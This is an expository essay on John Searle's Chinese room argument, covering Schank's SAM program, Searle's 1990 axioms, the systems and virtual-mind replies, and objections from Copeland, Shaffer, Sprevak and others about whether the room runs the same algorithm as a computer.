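# Does the Chinese room argument apply to the algorithms in real AI systems?

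## What is the Chinese room, and what does it claim about computer programs?

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about computers and understanding that the American philosopher John Searle published in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers are so good that people outside think a native speaker wrote them. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. His claim covers every program, including the algorithms of every AI system, though he based the scene on one family of programs from the 1970s.

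### Stories about restaurants

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson worked with a group at Yale on programs that answer questions about short stories. Much of the difficulty is in answering questions about things a story leaves out. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the example of a man who orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it will answer no, though no sentence in the story states this.

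In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank supplied the missing knowledge as a "script", a fixed sequence of actions that describes a familiar situation. His restaurant script, written from the customer's point of view, has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene lists actions in a small code, in which INGEST means eating and ATRANS means handing something over, such as a menu or a tip.

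The program that applied these scripts was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* reproduces a sample session. In its eight-sentence story, John goes to a restaurant, where a hostess seats him and gives him a menu. A waiter comes, John orders lobster and gets it quickly, and he leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster", although the story never mentions eating, because the script supplies that event. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM printed "No, the hostess gave John a menu."

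Lehnert traced the second half of that answer to a rule. In the script the customer always gets a menu, but anyone may bring it, so the program treated the question as being about who brought the menu and looked that up. It answered why-questions using a small hierarchy of goals, in which getting a menu sits below ordering, so "Why did the hostess give John a menu?" produced "So John could order." Programmers had written the script, the rule and the hierarchy by hand.

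SAM's makers, Schank and Abelson, described it in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) as capable of using scripts "to understand". In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they attributed SAM's limits to its supply of scripts. If scripts were the basic elements of all stories, they wrote, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge, but nobody could put in every script. In a footnote, Searle declined to attribute the claims he was attacking to Schank himself. This was perhaps generous, since Schank wrote in 1978 that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*).

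### The scene of 1980

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes, so he puts himself in the computer's place. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. He is given a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first, and then a third, with more English rules for handing back certain Chinese symbols in response to others. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside have names for all these things that he does not know, taken directly from Schank's work.

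| In the room | Name used outside | Counterpart in SAM |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese writing | "script" | The restaurant script |
| Second batch | "story" | The eight sentences about John |
| Third batch | "questions" | "What did John eat?" |
| Symbols that the operator hands back | "answers to the questions" | "Lobster" |
| Rules in English | "program" | The procedures that match questions to the script |

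"Script" here is Schank's technical term, and has nothing to do with handwriting. The operator, Searle himself, stands where the computer stood.

Now suppose that the operator gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's. Suppose also that he gets stories and questions in English, and that his answers to those seem equally good from outside. He understands the English stories, but Searle thought it quite obvious that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. Retellings often leave out the English half, but it matters because it lets the reader compare the Chinese case with a case of real understanding in the same person.

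Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains human understanding. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind. He took the Chinese room to show that the computer understands nothing. He also wrote that the example suggests the program explains nothing about human understanding, and that no one had given a reason to believe otherwise, but he did not claim to have demonstrated this.

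Searle wrote that his arguments did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. They would also apply, he said, to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, to Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, and to any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine (the abstract symbol-processing device that serves as the standard model of a computer). The program in the room is already more capable than SAM, which could handle restaurants, because its answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle specified almost nothing else about it except that its rules respond to the shapes of symbols.

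### Turing's paper machine

The idea of a person executing a program by hand predates the Chinese room. In 1948 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing theory, described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language that a person carries out step by step. He devised one for chess. No existing computer could run it, so Turing carried out the steps himself. Each move took him more than half an hour, according to *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (2017), and one of the games he played this way survives.

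The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical operator who, unlike Turing, has never heard of chess. The operator sits in a closed room, follows Turing's instructions, writes "N-KB3" on a slip of paper and pushes it under the door. A player outside moves a knight accordingly and pushes a reply back. The exchange produces a game of chess on the board outside, but the operator does not know that it is a game.

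It seems natural to say that chess is being played here, but odd to say that the operator knows how to play it. Many people will accept both claims, since playing chess may consist only of producing legal and sensible moves. But the dispute over the Chinese room is about whether understanding Chinese consists only of producing sensible answers, so the chess case cannot settle it.

### Functions, algorithms and programs

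The argument is about programs, a word that is easily confused with related terms. Multiplying 14 by 12 can illustrate the difference.

- **Function computed:** the pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever steps produce it. Multiplication pairs 14 and 12 with 168.
- **Algorithm:** a definite series of steps that computes a function. Different algorithms can compute the same one. Writing down twelve 14s and adding them up takes eleven additions; long multiplication needs two partial products, 28 and 140, and one addition.
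- **Program:** an algorithm written out for some machine or person to carry out, such as long multiplication in computer code or on a page of a schoolbook.
- **Implementation:** a physical process whose states and transitions match those the program lays down. A laptop can implement long multiplication, and so can a child with a pencil.
- **Syntax:** the properties of symbols that rules can respond to without regard to meaning, such as shape and order. A child who has learned by rote which figure to write beneath which others is responding to syntax.
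- **Semantics:** what symbols or inner states mean or are about. The figure "168" may give the number of eggs in fourteen boxes of a dozen, or of hours in a week, and nothing in its shape decides between them.

Searle also gave a simpler example. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will type "4", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. In 1980 he mostly described what was missing as "intentionality", the philosophical term for how a belief or desire is about something. By 1990 he preferred "semantics". He also pointed out that a computer could be made of toilet paper and small stones, an example he borrowed from Weizenbaum, or of water pipes. He argued that if a program can run on such materials, the program itself has none of the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

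Searle's claim covers all algorithms for answering Chinese questions, including those no one had yet thought of in 1980. He wrote that whatever formal principles one puts into the computer, a human being will be able to follow them without understanding anything. A cleverer algorithm would therefore not produce understanding. He rejected the narrower reading that two systems can compute the same function by different algorithms and the room happens to use a bad one.

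### The axioms of 1990

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, retold the scene in *Scientific American* with fewer parts. Schank's stories are gone. The operator has baskets of Chinese symbols, which are the "data base", and a rulebook with entries of the kind: take this squiggle from basket one and put it next to that squiggle from basket two. People outside hand in symbols that ask, unknown to him, for his favourite colour. He hands back symbols meaning that it is blue, but that he also likes green a lot. Searle then set out an argument in numbered steps:

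- Axiom 1: computer programs are formal, that is, syntactic.
- Axiom 2: human minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
- Axiom 3: syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
- Conclusion 1: programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

To see how the conclusion follows, suppose some program were enough for a mind. A mind has semantic contents (axiom 2), so the program would be enough for those contents. But the program is purely syntactic (axiom 1), so syntax would be enough for semantics, which axiom 3 rules out. The argument assumes that running a program adds nothing relevant to its syntax.

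The argument depends mostly on axiom 3, which Searle did not justify consistently. He first said that the Chinese room had demonstrated it. Later in the same article he called it, at one level, true by definition, and treated the difference between uninterpreted symbols and mental contents as a logical truth. If axiom 3 is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, but if the room has to establish it, then a principle about all syntax rests on one imagined case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says the usual reading is that the room has to establish the axiom.

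The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two arguments that go by the name "Chinese room". One of them, which uses no axiom about syntax, is based on the scene of Searle in the room and has two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese by doing so. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that strong AI is false. The argument depends on the verdict that the operator does not understand, and on the inference from there to "nothing understands merely by running this program", which we can call the transfer step. Critics who give the systems reply hold that the whole room understands and that the operator is only a part of it. They accept the verdict but reject the transfer step.

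The argument from the axioms does not need the room if axiom 3 is accepted on other grounds. A critic must then deny that a running program is only syntax or that syntax can never give rise to meaning. An objection may therefore defeat one argument but not the other. A reader persuaded by the systems reply still needs a response to axiom 3, and the operator's ignorance may remain hard to explain away even for someone who doubts that axiom.

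### What Searle did not try to prove

Searle did not claim that machines cannot think, although people often credit him with that view. In 1980 he wrote that a machine obviously could think, since human beings are thinking machines. In 1990 he wrote that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think either. He reasoned that anything a computation can simulate can be described as a computer. Computations can simulate brains at some levels, so brains can be described as computers, and brains think.

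Searle also had not tried to show that only biological systems can think. He wrote that they are the only ones known to do so, but that people might find others elsewhere in the universe or even build them, and he regarded the issue as "up for grabs". He even saw no logically compelling reason why his own computers, which give off heat and a humming noise, could not also give off consciousness. He thought the idea was scientifically out of the question, but the Chinese room argument was not supposed to refute it, because any such effect would come from the physics of the machine and not from the program.

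Some of Searle's blunter sentences go beyond these limits. In 1980 he wrote that the computer's understanding is not partial or incomplete but zero, like that of a car or an adding machine. That does not follow from Conclusion 1, which denies that a program *suffices* for understanding but leaves open whether some computer understands Chinese for a further reason. Searle relied on an extra premise, that the computer has nothing more than he has in the room. That premise was easy to accept for Schank's computer, but anyone applying it to another machine would have to argue for it again.

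The AI systems that now answer questions in Chinese differ from SAM in exactly the ways that Searle treated as details. In most of these systems, behavior depends mainly on numbers adjusted during training on data, not on rules that a programmer wrote. Searle claimed in 1990 that his argument also covers neural networks, and he imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people to support this. Whether he was right depends on three questions. Does a person working through a rulebook preserve the properties of a program that matter to understanding? Does the thought experiment fit systems that learned their rules from data? And if the person understands nothing, what follows about the algorithm they carried out?

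## How does a verdict on the person in the room become a verdict on every computer?

Searle moves from a verdict about one man in a room to a conclusion about every computer and every program. One can read this step as an argument from analogy or treat the man as an actual instance of a computer running the program. The two readings need different premises.

### Analogy or instance

Read as an analogy, the step goes like this:

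1. The operator follows the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the same program resembles the operator in every respect that matters to understanding.
3. If two things are alike in every respect that matters to understanding, either both understand or neither does.
4. So the computer does not understand Chinese.

Anyone who argues by analogy from the operator to the machine has to say which respects matter and then compare the two. Philosophers disagree about what the differences show. Margaret Boden (1988), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that the operator is a conscious agent and a computer's central processor is not. She thought that readers who put themselves in the operator's position would naturally miss the larger picture. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, drew the opposite lesson. The operator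 understands his English instructions, wants to learn Chinese, and knows that Chinese is a language whose symbols refer to things. A purely syntactic machine has none of these advantages, so Müller saw even less reason to credit it with understanding. An analogy can only make its conclusion likely, and someone would have to draw a new one for each new kind of machine.

Read as an instance, the step goes like this:

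1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then whatever ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The operator runs that program.
3. The operator does not understand Chinese.
4. So running that program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. The same would be true whatever program the operator ran.
6. So no program is enough, and no computer understands Chinese merely by running one.

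This step doesn't require comparing people with machines. If a doctor claims that a drug is enough to cure a disease in anyone, one patient who takes it and stays ill refutes the claim, however little he resembles her other patients.

Searle's wording shows that he meant the room as an instance of a digital computer. In a 1999 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". "Qua computer" means "considered just as a computer", which leaves out physical parts such as a laptop's fan and battery. In the same passage, and in his 1990 article, Searle inferred from the man's case that "any other digital computer" would also fail to understand, and "other" implies that the man is a digital computer too. In 1980 he wrote that "in the Chinese case the computer is me". He also wrote that he behaves like a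 computer, which suggests a comparison, but in the next sentence he called himself an instantiation of the program.

When the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's argument with a mistaken argument about light, he replied that arguments from analogy are "notoriously weak", because one must first establish that the two cases are analogous. He is therefore unlikely to have thought that his own argument was an argument from analogy.

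The instance reading also lets Searle use a premise his opponents accept. Supporters of strong AI held that only the program matters, so they cannot object that the man is made of flesh. Searle still has to prove that the man runs the program, that the man does not understand, and that the result holds for every program. Mark Sprevak has challenged the assumption that any system, such as a man in a room, can run any program. An older and more common objection is that the man by himself is not what runs the program.

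### Who runs the program?

The inference is valid only if "runs" means the same thing throughout. A laptop's processor carries out instructions one after another, but we say the laptop runs the word processor, and the laptop includes the memory that holds the program and the document. The operator does the processor's job, and to do it he needs a ledger of rules, scratch paper for calculations and banks of Chinese symbols.

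Defenders of the systems reply hold that the man, the ledger, the paper and the symbols together run the program and together understand Chinese. If they are right about what runs the program, the premise that the operator runs it is false. It becomes true if "runs" means "carries out the steps of". But then Searle's opening premise would be that whatever carries out the steps of the right program understands Chinese, and a supporter of strong AI need not believe that about a processor. Schank himself was not careful about what was supposed to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributed understanding to the computer in the title of his 1978 paper and to the program in the text.

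Copeland argued in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that Searle's inference is invalid, without claiming that the room understands. Searle's premise is about the man, but his conclusion is about the system the man belongs to. Copeland compared this with inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, its cleaner, never has. That premise can be true while the conclusion is false, so any argument of the same form is invalid. The man's failure to understand therefore doesn't settle whether the system understands. Copeland agreed with Searle that SAM did not understand its stories, but denied that the argument proved it.

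In a later version of the example, a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but the organization he works for may have some. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, called this comparison fallacious, because the law creates companies to act as proxies for individuals and nothing similar is true of the room. That is a fair point about companies, but Searle's inference still needs the premise that understanding, unlike assets, can never belong to a whole without belonging to the part that does the work, and he would have to argue for this. Damper made a stronger point when he said that Copeland's objection differs little from a systems reply whose supporters claim only that the system *could* understand.

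Searle found it hard to take the systems reply seriously because he could not see how combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could form a system that does. He wrote to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that all the paper in the world adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett quoted the letter in The New York Review of Books and replied that Searle had misunderstood, since nobody had claimed that the larger system gives the man himself any new powers.

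Searle also thought that the systems reply would attribute minds to too many things. He argued that, at some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, and he saw no principled reason to say that the Chinese-answering system understands but the stomach doesn't. A supporter of strong AI will say that the stomach runs the wrong programs and takes in food, not information. Searle expected this objection and wrote that the Chinese symbols carry no more information to the operator than food does, and that outsiders could treat food as information if they liked. The dispute is then about whether a running program has any meaning of its own, which his axiom about syntax denies.

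### Memorizing the rulebook

Searle's main answer was to imagine that the operator memorizes the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head and walks out of the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle concluded that if the operator doesn't understand, neither does the system, because the system is just a part of him.

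The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a later idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They described Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook, and argued that the notebook can be part of his mind. If Otto can move some of his memory onto paper, Searle's operator should be able to do the reverse and take over whatever the ledger and the paper contributed.

Copeland pointed out that Searle's answer needs two additional premises. One is that the system is part of the operator. The other is that if a person cannot do something, then no part of him can do it, which Copeland called the part-of principle. Searle gave no reason to believe this principle, and Copeland offered a counterexample. In it, AI researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex, leaving his other faculties intact. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements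 about past and future. The man stares at a screen as formulas go in and proofs come out, but they mean nothing to him, so a part of him can prove the theorems although he cannot.

If Searle replied that the man *can* prove the theorems because a part of him does, he would have to disregard the man's own denial. He would then also have to disregard the memorizing operator's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle's whole argument depends on accepting that denial.

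Damper thought the kidnapping wildly implausible, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who sided with Searle against the systems reply, dismissed such stories as "heroics". But Searle's operator has memorized a program that passes for a native speaker, so implausibility is a weak objection for either side to raise. A better objection is that understanding may not be like proving theorems. Someone could accept that a patch of cortex produces proofs but deny that it understands them. Searle would then need a narrower principle that covers understanding but not theorem-proving. Copeland doubted that Searle could find one, partly because Searle did not think that only whole persons understand things. Searle had said he saw nothing odd in the idea that his brain understands English.

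Memorizing may also make the verdict on the operator less certain. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He admitted that a schoolchild has a teacher's help, whereas the operator doesn't know that he is answering questions.

Some of Searle's critics suggested that the memorizing man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the *operator* knows about the Chinese symbols. The critics were asking whether anything else in the man knows more, and the operator can't answer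 that.

### A mind that is neither the man nor the room

Cole (1984), in *Thought and thought experiments*, and later the philosopher Ned Block argued that memorizing the program would not turn the man into the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought he would be more like someone with multiple personalities, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese.

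The idea of two persons in one head leads to what philosophers call the virtual mind reply. Its supporters say that a running program may create a new subject, distinct from both the operator and the whole room. Marvin Minsky suggested this when Searle's article appeared in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Similarly, one machine can run two computer game characters at once, one clever and one stupid, and neither character is identical with the machine. For supporters of this reply, the issue is whether running the program creates understanding of Chinese, even if the man, the computer and the room don't have it.

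Cole developed this reply in the 1990s, complaining that Searle had left the conversation vague. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, where he lives, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. The answers won't be Searle's, since his memories, beliefs and personality have no effect on them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, and Searle's failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does. Cole then imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker have different memories and opinions, and each denies knowing the other's language. A single mind cannot have both sets of traits, so Cole inferred that there would be two minds, and that neither would be the system that produces them.

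Cole showed only that if there were any understanding of Chinese, it would not be the operator's. He didn't show that there is any, since a novelist can also write two characters who contradict each other without either of them understanding anything. His conclusion is still a problem for Searle, who was relying on the operator's report. Searle would have to change his opening premise to say that if a program were enough to create understanding of Chinese, then something would understand Chinese wherever the program ran. The room would then show that a program isn't enough only if nothing in the room understood Chinese, and the operator can speak only for himself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing in the same place at the same time.

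The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, full of people doing the processing. He thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding accompanied their work without affecting their own consciousness. Many readers will share his reaction, but it is unclear whether it counts as evidence.

Cole had already tested this kind of reaction in 1984, on a case where everyone knows the answer. He supposed that each neuron in his brain is conscious and aware of what happens to it: it receives neurotransmitters from its neighbors, fires, and releases neurotransmitters onto other neurons. These neurons would find it implausible that their collective activity produced someone who understands English, but they would be wrong, because it produces Cole. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, they could together produce a man who understands English and no Chinese.

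"The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich (writing as A. Dneprov), contains an earlier version of the neurons' mistake. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that they have proved that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Cole's neurons could use the same argument to conclude that Cole does not think.

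Cole's example undermines the inference by showing that the things doing the work can be ignorant while their work produces someone who understands. A defender of Searle can point out that each neuron does only a tiny share of the work, whereas the memorizing operator performs every step. Searle also held that brains produce understanding through their physical powers and not by running a program, so he was never committed to drawing conclusions about a brain from the ignorance of its neurons. Both points are fair, but neither makes the inference valid. Still, Cole's example gives no positive reason to think that the room, or anyone in it, understands Chinese.

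### Nothing in the room supplies meanings

Searle had a better argument than the one about parts, although he gave it only a couple of sentences. Someone who only shuffles symbols never gets at their meanings, Searle wrote in 1990, and he thought that the same goes for the room as a whole. He is not inferring here that the whole must lack whatever the part lacks. He gives a reason why the operator fails to understand and then applies the same reason to the room:

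1. The operator doesn't understand because he has only the shapes of the symbols and rules about those shapes, from which he cannot learn what the symbols mean.
2. The whole room contains only more shapes and more rules about shapes.
3. So the room doesn't understand either.

Copeland's example of the cleaner is not a counterexample to this version. Bill, the cleaner, has sold no pyjamas to Korea because selling is not his job, and that reason doesn't apply to his company. If he had sold none because Korea had banned pyjama imports, the company would have sold none either. Postulating a virtual mind doesn't obviously help, since that mind would have only the same squiggles to work with.

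Critics can still question whether the operator fails to understand because he lacks access to meanings. John Haugeland held that the operator's failure to understand is irrelevant because he merely implements the mind in question. Consciously carrying out the operations that make up someone's mind is different from having that mind. If this is why the operator doesn't understand, his lack of access to meanings may not matter, since native speakers don't find out what their words mean by inspecting their own neurons.

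Critics can also question whether the room contains only shapes. SAM's script connects ordering a meal with eating it, and supporters of strong AI believed that enough such connections would amount to knowing what the words mean. To deny this, Searle needs his axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The best version of the transfer step therefore depends on the axiom and cannot also be evidence for it, although on the usual reading of Searle's argument, the room is that evidence.

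### From one run to every program

Even if Searle is right that neither the man nor the room understands Chinese, he has imagined only one run of one program. He still has to show that no other program could produce understanding.

A proof about one triangle holds for all triangles if it uses nothing peculiar to that one. Searle reasoned in a similar way. He wrote that he could have any formal program you like and still understand nothing, since this verdict depends only on the rules responding to the shapes of symbols, as they do in every program. But readers reach the verdict by picturing a scene with particular details, such as baskets of symbols and a rulebook that one person can use. It is hard to know whether they would reach the same verdict if those details changed. Damper blamed more than two decades of inconclusive debate on how much the thought experiment leaves to its audience.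 People fill in the details differently and then disagree about what would refute it.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, traced the problem to a single premise. He broke the story down into six claims, among them that the person in the room knows no Chinese and that his handling of Chinese strings is behaviorally indistinguishable from a fluent speaker's. Searle then needs the premise that if these six claims can all be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer divided this premise into two parts:

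- If the six claims can all be true together, the person in the room does not have a native speaker's mental states.
- If the person in the room does not have those mental states, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer did not dispute the claim about the person. But Searle needs the further claim about syntax in general to reach any conclusion about AI, and Shaffer called that a very strong modal claim, meaning a claim about what is possible or necessary. For the argument to work, the further claim would have to be true in every possible world, that is, in every way things might have been.

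Shaffer described a possible world in which the inference from the person in the room to every computer fails. This world is like ours except that its laws of nature allow meanings to emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The person in the room may know no Chinese there because his rules are not rich enough, but a richer system would give rise to meanings, so Searle's story would be true and his conclusion false. Shaffer saw no contradiction in such a world, since ours already has emergent properties such as liquidity, and he allowed that the world he described might be the actual one. He preferred this objection to the usual systems replies because he thought their supporters beg the question when they assert that the room, or the man, understands Chinese.

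Searle could respond that the example works only because the room's rules are too simple, and that he had allowed his opponents to choose any program they liked. Shaffer accepts that in his world a person running a rich enough program would understand Chinese. Searle would say that nobody can imagine this happening just because someone is following rules about shapes. But what we can imagine is a poor guide here, since the extra law of nature is there to produce a result we would not expect.

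Searle could also say that the extra law produces the understanding in Shaffer's world, and that syntax assisted by a law of nature is no longer syntax by itself. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the right program *is* a mind. It is less effective against someone who claims only that running certain programs produces understanding under the laws of our world. To refute that claim, Searle would need to know what those laws permit, which he cannot learn by imagining a room.

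### An explanation still owed

Müller agreed that the verdict on the system does not follow from the verdict on the operator, but he did not think this defeats the argument. On his reading, Searle challenged others to explain *how* a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. He wrote that the belief that a symbol-manipulating system can understand is now in doubt and would need positive support.

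On this weaker reading, the room shows only that answers as good as a native speaker's don't prove that a machine understands what it is answering. The room's answers are that good, yet the only person producing them understands none of them. Anyone who still thinks there is understanding in the room ought to say what has it and how it comes about. Müller himself did not expect a purely syntactic system to acquire meanings, because he thought that tying a symbol to a particular thing requires a desire to refer to that thing, and such a system has no desires.

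Copeland would not concede even this much. He thought the argument was no help in deciding whether a symbol processor can have intentionality. Brains need such an explanation too. Nobody has fully explained how a brain understands English when none of its neurons does, and Searle, who credited the brain's causal powers, did not say which of them are responsible. But we can wait for that explanation because we already know that people with brains understand English. We don't know in advance that any program understands anything, so a supporter of strong AI can't simply assume that one does.

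The analogy also matters again on the weaker reading, because a reason for suspicion carries over only to similar cases, whereas a counterexample refutes a general claim whether or not other cases resemble it. We have good reason to be suspicious of a machine that works much as the operator does, finding symbols by their shapes and copying out others, and less reason if it works differently. The missing explanation would also have to be about the particular machine. It would have to start from whatever training produced in a learned system, but in SAM it would have only a restaurant script and some rules that programmers wrote by hand to start from, which is little material.

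## Does the room run the same algorithm as the computer?

Searle needs the operator to be able to run the same program as the computer, whatever that program is. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as running the same program. Two systems might only need to give the same answers, or they might also need to reach those answers by the same steps, or even to be machines of the same kind.

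### One product, three methods

A person can find the product of 23 and 17, which is 391, in different ways. With a stored table of products, she finds row 23 and column 17 and copies out the number. With repeated addition, she starts with 23 and adds 23 to the total sixteen times, passing through 46, 69 and 92 on the way to 368 and 391. With long multiplication, she starts with the 7 of 17. Seven times 3 is 21, so she writes 1 and carries 2. Seven times 2 is 14, and the carried 2 makes 16, which gives her 161. The 1 of 17 stands for ten, so she writes 230 underneath and adds the two rows to get 391.

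An examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell these people apart, but the methods differ in other ways:

| | Stored table | Repeated addition | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the way to 391 | None | 46, 69, 92 and so on up to 368 | 161 and 230 |
| Change needed for 23 × 18 | A different cell | One more addition | 184 in place of 161 |
| Work for 2,317 × 4,652 | One lookup, in a table of about 100 million entries | 4,651 additions | 16 one-digit products and a sum of four rows |
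| Result for 23 × 17 if the person thinks 7 × 3 is 24 | 391 | 391 | 394 |

We can therefore distinguish three grades of sameness:

- **Same function:** two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs. All three people do this.
- **Same algorithm:** they also go through the same steps, as two people doing long multiplication do.
- **Same algorithm on the same kind of machine:** the thing that carries out the steps also works in the same way, as with two laptops of the same model.

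In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) used similar levels, which go back to the vision scientist David Marr, to classify objections to conscious computers. Their example is sorting a list. Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, while merge sort orders small groups and then combines them, but both produce the same list. They noted that people often confuse the functions a system can compute with the algorithms it uses.

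Strong AI is a claim about algorithms, and Searle treated it as one. In a 2010 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "same implemented program" defines a class of systems independently of their physical makeup. If the operator only computes the same function as the computer, he may be running a different program, and his failure to understand Chinese would not be evidence about the computer's program.

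Philosophers disagree about what makes two physical processes runs of the same algorithm. As Campero and colleagues explain, Searle and Hilary Putnam held that it depends on the observer. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini look at what causes what inside the system, and at what it would have done with other inputs. By their standard, bubble sort on a Mac and bubble sort on a Lenovo are the same algorithm. Searle's own view doesn't help him here, because if no fact settles which program a system runs, then no fact makes the operator run the computer's program. But he can use his opponents' standard to argue against them. The operator would have handed back different symbols if the questions had been different, which by that standard counts in favor of his running the same algorithm as the computer.

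### What the Church–Turing thesis guarantees

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined exactly what it means to solve a problem by a step-by-step method. Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and applying them. Turing used what we now call a Turing machine, and proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a definite step-by-step method can compute. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "definite step-by-step method" is an informal idea.

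*From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis* (Petters and Jung, 2018) points out that Turing was analyzing what a human mathematician does when following a finite set of precise instructions. Searle's operator does almost the same thing, so with enough time and paper, the operator can compute any function that a digital computer can.

But the thesis guarantees only that the functions match. If a machine multiplies 23 by 17, some rulebook will lead the operator to 391, but he may not use the machine's method. Turing's proof has the same limit. It shows how to turn a method in Church's notation into a Turing machine with the same outputs, but as Campero and colleagues stress, this doesn't make the two methods identical.

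Searle relied on the thesis to extend his argument from one program to all programs. According to Petters and Jung, he invoked it in a later paper, *The Critique of Cognitive Reason*, to claim that for any algorithm there is a Turing machine that can implement it. Petters and Jung accept this claim on the common understanding of "algorithm". But if repeated addition and long multiplication count as different algorithms, the thesis supports only the weaker claim that for any algorithm, some Turing machine computes the same function.

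### Programs that the room might not be able to run

Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, turned this gap into an objection:

1. Searle concludes that no program is enough for understanding, so the room must be able to run any program.
2. He assumes that the Church–Turing thesis entitles him to say that it can.
3. The thesis does not entitle him to say this.
4. It is also false that the room can run any program.
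5. So understanding may still consist in running some program, even if nothing in the room ever understands Chinese.

Unlike defenders of the systems reply, Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room at all, as Filipović notes in *Chinese Room and Program Identity* (2017). Sprevak therefore doesn't have to say what in the room understands Chinese.

The room might be unable to run some programs, because a computer may have basic operations that a person with pencil and paper lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related point that Copeland made in 2002. A brain might have basic operations that nobody can carry out by hand as a clerical routine, so the Church–Turing thesis does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every brain. The encyclopedia's example is genuine randomness. This is a good objection to conclusions about brains, but it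 matters less for digital computers, which normally use "pseudo-random" numbers that the operator can also calculate. Some programs are also meant for many processors working at once, but Searle held that a serial machine can do the same computations.

Petters and Jung raised a different problem. The Church–Turing thesis covers programs that receive all their input at the start and then produce an output. An operating system takes in new input at unpredictable moments and may never finish. Computer scientists have several mathematical models of such interactive programs, but none can do everything the others can, so there is no equivalent thesis for interactive programs. Petters and Jung agreed with Searle about the programs that the thesis covers, but thought that we would have to examine the other kinds one by one.

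They are right that Searle can't draw a conclusion about interactive programs from the thesis. But this doesn't show that the operator can't run such programs, since he can read new slips as they arrive, keep notes and look at a clock. Petters and Jung also imagined an operator whose instructions tell him to look for patterns in his own use of the rules, and suggested that meaning could emerge this way. An operator who notices that rule 40 usually follows rule 12 has learned something about the rulebook, but he still doesn't know that a certain symbol refers to hamburgers.

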